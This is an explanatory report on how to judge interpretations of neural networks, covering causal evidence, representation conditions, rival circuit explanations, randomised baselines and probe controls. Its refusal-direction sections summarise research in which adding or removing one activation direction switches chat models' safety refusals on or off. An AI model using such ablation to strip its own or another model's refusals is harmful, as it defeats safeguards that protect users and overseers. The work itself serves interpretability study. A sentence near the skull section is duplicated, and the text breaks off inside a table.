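# How to judge an interpretation of a neural network: by prediction and control, or by recovery of the model's own concepts

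## What are the two standards for judging an interpretation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Such explanations are needed because nobody writes down the method a network uses to, for example, translate languages or answer medical questions. Developers write a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, called parameters, that determine what the finished network does.

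Interpretability researchers study a network's internal states and try to label them. They might report that one state stands for negative sentiment, or that another makes a chatbot refuse a request. Researchers have not settled what makes such a label correct. It may be enough that the label helps people predict and control the network, or the label may also have to name something that the network itself computes with.

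### Activations and directions

A neural network works in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the second layer. Each later layer does the same, and the last layer's list is the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l, and y = a⁽ᴸ⁾ for the output of a network with L layers. The list a⁽ˡ⁾ that layer l computes for one input is called an activation.

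A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list for each one. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares it to a computer memory that parts of the network can read from and write to.

An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow, which is also a list of 4,000 numbers. Researchers can measure how far an activation lies along the arrow, and push the activation further along it by adding a multiple of the arrow.

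Many single neurons (single entries in the list) respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, so researchers turned to directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions, that a combination of concepts is the sum of their arrows, and that the length along an arrow gives the concept's intensity. The paper distinguishes a weak version, in which this is true of some concepts, from a strong version, in which it is true of all. The strong version is false for some networks. In this report, a "feature" is any direction or subspace that someone has proposed as representing a concept, whether or not the proposal is right.

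The "refusal direction" is probably the best-known example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal state behind this behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at several token positions just after the user's text. This gave them a set of candidate directions, and they kept the one that best switched refusal on and off in further prompts while changing little else. When they added this direction to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

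The name therefore refers to whatever direction results from contrasting two sets of prompts, subtracting, and selecting by the effect on behaviour. The word "the" is doubtful, because the same method can produce more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, repeated the subtraction for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining hate speech to declining a question that is too incomplete to answer, and got 11 different directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, typical pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, although the way it refused varied, such as citing a policy or asking for missing context.

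### Instrumental adequacy and ontological faithfulness

An explanation is instrumentally adequate if it helps people predict and control the network, whether or not it describes what is inside. It is ontologically faithful if the variables it names are ones the network actually computes with. The name "refusal direction" meets the first standard if people can use the direction to predict and control refusals. It meets the second only if the direction carries a quantity that the network computes between request and reply and that later layers use.

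The two standards often appear in the same document. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network instrumentally, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. A few pages later they ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which assumes that it has natural divisions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that any one way of dividing up a network is the true one, and would judge each by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers still disagree about whether meeting those criteria is enough.

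Prediction and control are also different achievements, although people tend to mention them together. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle doesn't cause one. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations, can have the same limitation. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe was highly accurate, but steering along its direction (adding that vector to the activations while the model runs) did not reliably change behaviour.

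An interpretation can also give control without prediction. In the experiments by Joad and colleagues, a strong enough push made the models refuse nearly everything, including benign prompts. Knowing that the push works does not help anyone predict which requests the same model would refuse without it. Researchers who make an instrumental claim ought to specify whether it offers prediction or control, and for which inputs.

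### Refusal on Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example.

On the rung of association, researchers observe the model without intervening. They run a set of prompts through it, record the activation h at some layer, and note whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0). If knowing h improves the prediction of y, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both h and the reply. Harmfulness is the obvious candidate, since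 a classifier that actually detects harmfulness will predict refusals quite well.

On the rung of intervention, researchers replace the activation with a chosen value, h′, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" marks the forced change, with the ordinary refusal rate p(y). The yoga experiment is an example. It supports the claim that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the direction is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for untested kinds of prompt.

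A cause can be sufficient without being necessary. When Joad and colleagues computed a direction from safety prompts and removed it from the model, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories such as incomplete questions, so something else was producing those refusals. Steering may also work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. For these reasons, Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector a control handle, and hold that more evidence is needed to show that it corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation.

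Questions on the counterfactual rung concern a single run. For example, if a model complied with a particular harmful request, we can ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. A good answer supports a claim only about that run. Extending the claim to new inputs requires a structural model, which describes which variables depend on which.

This rung looks easier for networks than for people, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and alter one activation the second time, while a patient cannot both take and not take a drug on the same morning. But rerunning the prompt settles only questions about raw numbers. "Would the model have refused if it had registered the request as harmful?" is a question about a concept, and to answer it a researcher must first decide which numbers to change and which to hold fixed.

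Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern more to the field's new terminology than to unreliable findings.

### What would make a concept the model's own

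The ladder sorts evidence about causes, but a complete causal account of activations could still leave out what they represent. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, the thing or property it stands for. In "the refusal direction", the direction is the vehicle and refusal is the supposed content.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes conditions for linking the two. Harding turns three ideas common in the philosophy of cognitive science into tests on activations. The conditions apply to a property Z, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and to the whole pattern of activations a network produces across a task's inputs.

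The activations must carry information about Z. Harding measures this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is at least H(Z | h), the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with low loss guarantees that the activations carry a minimum amount of information about Z. This requirement is easy to meet. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

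Later computation must use the information. To test this, researchers alter the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about Z, leave information about other properties intact, and check whether the network does worse at its task. Changing only the information about Z is difficult. Harding describes BERT, an early language model from Google, choosing between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. If BERT chooses at random after an edit erases the nouns' grammatical number, that doesn't show BERT was using number, because the same edit may have scrambled what the activation carried about the grammar of the whole sentence.

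Finally, the activation must be able to misrepresent Z. Harding requires this because explanations of networks are often explanations of mistakes. Suppose BERT marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it classed "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word. To test for misrepresentation, researchers move the activation towards the correct value and check whether the output improves. Millière and Buckner report a similar experiment from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations tied to subject-verb agreement, adjusted them, and improved the model's performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats such results as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax.

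A toy circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) meets all three conditions. It takes two pairs of inputs. The internal variable B₁ is 1 when the first pair match, B₂ is 1 when the second pair match, and the output is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal. If the second pair are two facial expressions, B₂ carries information about whether the faces match, and the output depends on B₂. If someone sets B₂ to 0 while both faces are smiling, B₂ is wrong and makes the output wrong.

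Trained networks are less tidy than this circuit. One might behave the same way except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We could say that its version of B₂ misrepresents that pair, or that it correctly represents an odd property, "matching, or being that pair". The second description fits the network better. Calling the case an error means preferring a simpler and slightly less accurate description, and Geiger and colleagues recognize that this preference needs a reason. They suggest that simpler descriptions may predict better in general, or that the larger system may treat the output as a mistake.

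*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a task, and also objects to making representation relative to a task. Harding claims only that the conditions are building blocks for a theory, and that different theories will use them differently. *Use and usability* (2026) suggests counting it as another kind of misrepresentation when a system misuses sound information in an internal state. When a person wears prism glasses, information about an object's location survives fairly well through the visual system, but the hand reaches to the wrong place. A network might likewise produce a wrong answer from an accurate internal state.

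### Which concept is it?

A state could meet all three conditions for more than one property. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats and not about dogs or cat-shaped things. If the cats are the only cat-shaped things in the test photographs, the tests for information and use will give the same results under either label. A porcelain cat would separate the labels, but only for someone who already has a view about content, because responding to it would be an error if the state means "cat" and correct if it means "cat-shaped thing".

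Philosophers have tried to explain what an internal state means by the inputs that trigger it, the behaviour it leads to, the examples that shaped it during training, and its relations to other internal states. Some look instead for a match in structure between a whole set of internal states and the domain they concern. Geiger and colleagues rely on causal role, at least for variables between inputs and outputs whose meaning is already fixed.

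Experiments can provide some evidence about which concepts a model uses when it refuses a request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mostly by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the full prompt, which comes after fixed text added by the chat format, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Each place yields a direction, and pushing a harmless request's activations along either direction makes the model refuse. Refusal rates alone therefore can't show which direction represents harmfulness and which represents refusal.

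Zhao and colleagues then added a question after each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the usual answer is "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but weaker evidence that the second one represents refusal. A reader commenting on the team's post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. A team member replied that the direction's name was "mainly a functional description", and left open whether these models have a concept of declining or have only learned to produce the words that usually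 go with it.

That exchange depends on two senses of the phrase "true concept". A true concept in the weak sense is a variable that the network uses, and in the strong sense it is a variable with the same content as our word for it. The refusal direction may well carry a true concept in the weak sense, but whether it carries one in the strong sense remains an open question.

The variables a network computes with can differ widely from the concepts people would expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators recognised only in retrospect. These networks computed with real variables, and ontological faithfulness, as defined above, requires only the weak reading. But a label in plain English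 usually implies the strong one. Someone who sees a variable labelled "fish" in such an image model will expect it to respond to a fish in the sea, but it may not, because no fingers are present.

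## Can two explanations fit equally well and disagree about the inside?

If a variable responds to fingers, a photograph of a fish in the sea is enough to show that "fish" is the wrong label for it. Other explanations are harder to tell apart because they describe different computations but agree with every available observation. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but predict the same experimental results.

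Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence fixes its answer. Suppose each possible answer θ implies a probability distribution P_θ over the data that researchers might observe. The answer is identifiable if different answers always imply different distributions, so that θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. Often the evidence only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of answers that all imply the same distribution.

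Identifiability also depends on which tests are available. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them can't show which one it is, but testing them with a magnet can.

### A rotated code

Suppose a network computes two numbers for each short audio clip, and a later stage, the decoder, turns them into the output. The numbers are (1, 0) for speech, (0, 1) for music and (1, 1) for both at once. A researcher would label the first coordinate "speech" and the second "music".

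A second network could rotate this code by 45 degrees, turning (s, m) into ((s − m)/√2, (s + m)/√2). Speech then becomes (0.71, 0.71) and music becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Its decoder rotates the code back before doing anything else. If z is the original code, R the rotation and D the original decoder, the second network's output is D(R⁻¹(Rz)) = D(z). This equals the first network's output on every clip, including untested ones.

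The first new coordinate measures speech minus music, and the second measures speech plus music. "Speech" is the right label for the first coordinate in only one of the two networks, but any set of inputs and outputs could have come from either network.

Looking inside the network removes only part of the problem. A researcher who can read an activation knows where it lies in activation space, but still has to choose axes for describing it. Steering doesn't settle the choice, because pushing the activation in a given direction has the same effect on the output whichever axes the researcher uses. The network's neurons are one possible set of axes, but many neurons are hard to label.

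A common tie-breaker is to prefer sparse codes, in which few numbers are far from zero. One measure of sparsity is the sum of the absolute values, where a smaller sum means a sparser code. For a clip of speech, the original code gives 1 + 0 = 1 and the rotated code gives 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41. The totals are the same for a clip of music, so the original axes are preferred under this measure.

The rule selects the original axes only if few enough clips contain both speech and music. For a clip with both, the original code (1, 1) sums to 2, while the rotated code (0, 1.41) sums to 1.41. If a fraction p of the clips contain both and the rest contain one, the original code averages 1 + p and the rotated code averages 1.41. The rule therefore selects the rotated axes once p exceeds about 0.41. In a collection of film trailers, where music plays under most of the speech, it would probably select "speech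 plus music" as a basic concept.

Anyone who relies on sparsity, as users of sparse autoencoders do, therefore needs a reason to think that the network's concepts rarely occur together. Joshi and colleagues point to proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without some added assumption. More varied data can help, because a method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. It may be able to separate them if some pairs of texts differ in sentiment but not in topic.

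### Counting the explanations of one small network

The audio example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often trained networks have this problem. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

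In one search, researchers first looked for where a network computes XOR. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR.

Many neurons allow more than one reading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.7. A reading counts only if the later neurons also have readings consistent with it, but the circuits still had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

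The other search began with an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these formulas use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas and tested two of them. For each, they looked for neurons that matched the formula's steps, so that changing the neurons' states had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Causal abstraction, the subject of a later section, builds on this kind of test.

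Some of this variety is harmless. Two circuits that differ by one idle connection count as two explanations, and a circuit that computes XOR in isolation may not be the part that computes it in the full network. The matches to two different algorithms are more troubling, because that test already intervenes on the network's internal states yet doesn't determine which intermediate steps the network takes.

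As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

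Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so these counts do not carry over directly. But Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### The clock and the pizza

Separately trained networks can also compute the same answers in different ways. The best-known case is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to do this with a 59-hour clock. The networks they studied most closely all began by representing each number as a point on a circle.

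The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is 90 degrees, so the total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. A network that represents each angle by its coordinates, cosine and sine, has to multiply them to add two angles, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and checks where it falls inside the circle. On a clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each sum has its own line, and so its own pair of slices. Finding the right slice requires absolute values but no multiplication.

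This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

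Both kinds of network answer correctly, but they score the candidate answers differently. For a candidate c, the clock algorithm gives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The pizza algorithm gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor lowers the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle, but the correct answer still scores highest.

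Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell their networks apart. In one network they had switched off attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each input. On each of that network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula. A standard transformer looked more like a clock. The scores therefore seemed to show which formula each network used, which the answers alone had not.

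*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later reopened the question by arguing that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. The paper relates this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, though less exactly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out the correct one. On this view, the networks differ like two programs that run the same search procedure with different data structures.

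Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. They downloaded two of the original trained networks and plotted the values entering a group of first-layer neurons. Adding angles should produce a ring of points, while averaging should produce a filled disc. Both networks, including the supposed clock, produced a disc. They also trained hundreds more networks, with and without normal attention, and found the two kinds almost indistinguishable on their measures.

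So the standard example of two mechanisms producing the same behaviour may be much closer to one mechanism. The two original networks still differ, though. On a scale where 1 means that the scores do not depend on the distance between a and b, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.85 for the clock network and 0.17 for the pizza network. Whether this difference makes them two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

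### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the difference is easier to see. It uses networks that each generate a single image, one pixel at a time, by taking the pixel's position and outputting its colour. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form an image, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

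One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from slightly mutated versions. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights (the strengths of its connections) and trained it in the usual way, by many small corrections, to copy the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

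The two networks differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

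Kumar and colleagues think it's unlikely that the trained network has the same tidy code in rotated form, as the second audio network does. They re-plotted the trained network's activations along different axes. They also changed many weights together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and the bred skull still varied in meaningful ways while the trained one still lost its structure.

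*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which two representations can be equivalent under observation but still disagree under intervention. In the skull example, comparing pixels cannot reveal the difference, but a small change to the weights does.

 For the skull, no choice of pixel could reveal the difference, but a small change to the weights does.

The comparison covers only a few pictures, and the breeding process may have favoured orderly networks, since people chose parents whose variations looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar disorder. They note that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence about the model's internal structure, because a single adding mechanism could also get one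 of the sums wrong if it received poorly encoded numbers.

### Testing explanations against randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem, because several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Other researchers have reported this for methods including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction.

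The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

Here μ is the distribution of questions, q(C) is the true answer to question q about the network and its inputs, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures the gap between them. If a single explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, they may disagree about inputs that nobody has tested, so a tie can matter even to someone who only wants predictions. Because researchers always work from limited data, they should report how uncertain the estimate is, as they would in a clinical trial.

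This proposal leans towards the instrumental standard. It allows different explanations for different purposes, but which explanation is best for a given purpose is a factual question.

The paper also describes a more basic check, in which researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with randomised weights. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. A low p-value means that random copies rarely do so.

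The team tried this on BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe on each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and did the same for 20 randomly reinitialised copies. The probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. A random network scrambles words without necessarily erasing them, so a probe can still detect a word like "terrible".

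The result undermines the inference that a successful probe has found something BERT learned in training, but it does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if it beats every copy. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers.

Probes for parts of speech did pass the test in BERT's middle layers, as did probes for the locations of places in the final layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. But the test rules out only one rival explanation, that any network of this design would give the same result. The dead-salmon paper calls this a very low bar. The rival explanations of the XOR network could all beat a random baseline and still contradict each other.

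### When rival explanations share a structure

Having many explanations is less of a problem if they agree on something important. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers, but they agree about which of two days was warmer. Researchers could likewise report as their finding what all the equivalent explanations have in common.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, develop a version of this idea in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how either one works.

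Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not seem to matter for the task. It then measures how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If the two networks work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they work the same way, each network's own variants should be closer only about half the time. The score runs from 0 when the networks work differently to 1 when they work the same way.

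Sun and Toneva first tested this on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01 with each other.

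They then studied language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 family share one circuit for this task and models in the Pythia family share another. The new scores mostly matched that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

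These results support the idea that some facts about how a network works do not depend on picking one circuit. They give less support to the labels people attach. A linear map can undo a rotation, so this method would not distinguish the two audio networks. It could show that both keep track of speech and music in a two-dimensional space, but not whether "speech" or "speech minus music" is the basic variable. The method also requires first judging which parts of a network matter, and Méloux and colleagues' circuit counts suggest that this judgement may not have a unique answer.

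For larger models, the evidence on whether rival circuits share a structure is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different parts that are functionally interchangeable in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for such disagreements. A model may use several mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task, so circuits found on different versions of the task overlap little and transfer poorly.

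The number of competing explanations may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

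## What does a successful probe show?

Comparing a probe with probes on randomised networks, as the dead-salmon paper did for BERT, rules out one way a high score can mislead. The score can still mislead if the probe learned the task by itself, the input reveals the answer, or the network carries the information without using it.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs sentences through a network, saves the activation h for each noun, and labels each noun as singular or plural. Training then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe predicts the labels well. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences left out of training.

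A linear probe computes p = σ(w · h + b). Here h is the activation, w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h = (1.2, 0.3) and the trained probe has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b = 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83, so the probe gives an 83 per cent probability that the noun is plural.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this training as a search for a flat surface that separates the activations with a property from those without it. The weights w are perpendicular to that surface, so a linear probe also gives a direction that researchers can propose as the feature for that property.

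A nonlinear probe has one or more of its own layers of neurons between the activation and the answer. It can find information that no flat surface separates, but it can also do some of the computing itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an extreme case, in which a very powerful probe could recover the network's raw input from the activation and compute the answer from that input.

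### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which each word gets one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

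A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 neurons each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
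| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear ones are almost as good at memorising random labels. Their high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

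Selectivity can also change which layer looks most important. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may have scored better only because it is easier to identify the word from its activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks are not comparable. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for the control task just memorises each word's tag, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that high selectivity shows that the activations encode the property, and that low selectivity leaves the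 question open. The claim about high selectivity is less secure, because a control task tests only for the shortcut its designer thought of.

Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. At the main layers of interest, all 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

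Another shortcut is in the input itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the whole input allows. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents the locations of places. Garg tried to predict the locations without a language model, using only short runs of letters in the places' names. For places around the world, the letters explained 61 per cent of the variation, and the published probes explained 63 to 77 per cent of what remained. That second range is approximate, because Garg had to assume that all the variation could be explained. For places in New York City, the letters explained 33 per cent of the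 variation and the published probes 22 to 36 per cent, so there is no evidence that those probes found anything beyond the names.

### Removing what the probe found

A selective probe may still find information that the network never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by removing the information from BERT and checking whether its word predictions got worse.

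They trained a linear probe for a property and erased the component of every activation along the probe's directions. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces an activation h with h − (w · h)w. They then trained a new probe on what was left, erased its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Because erasing anything might harm BERT, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

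In the first experiment, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, and its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
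| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

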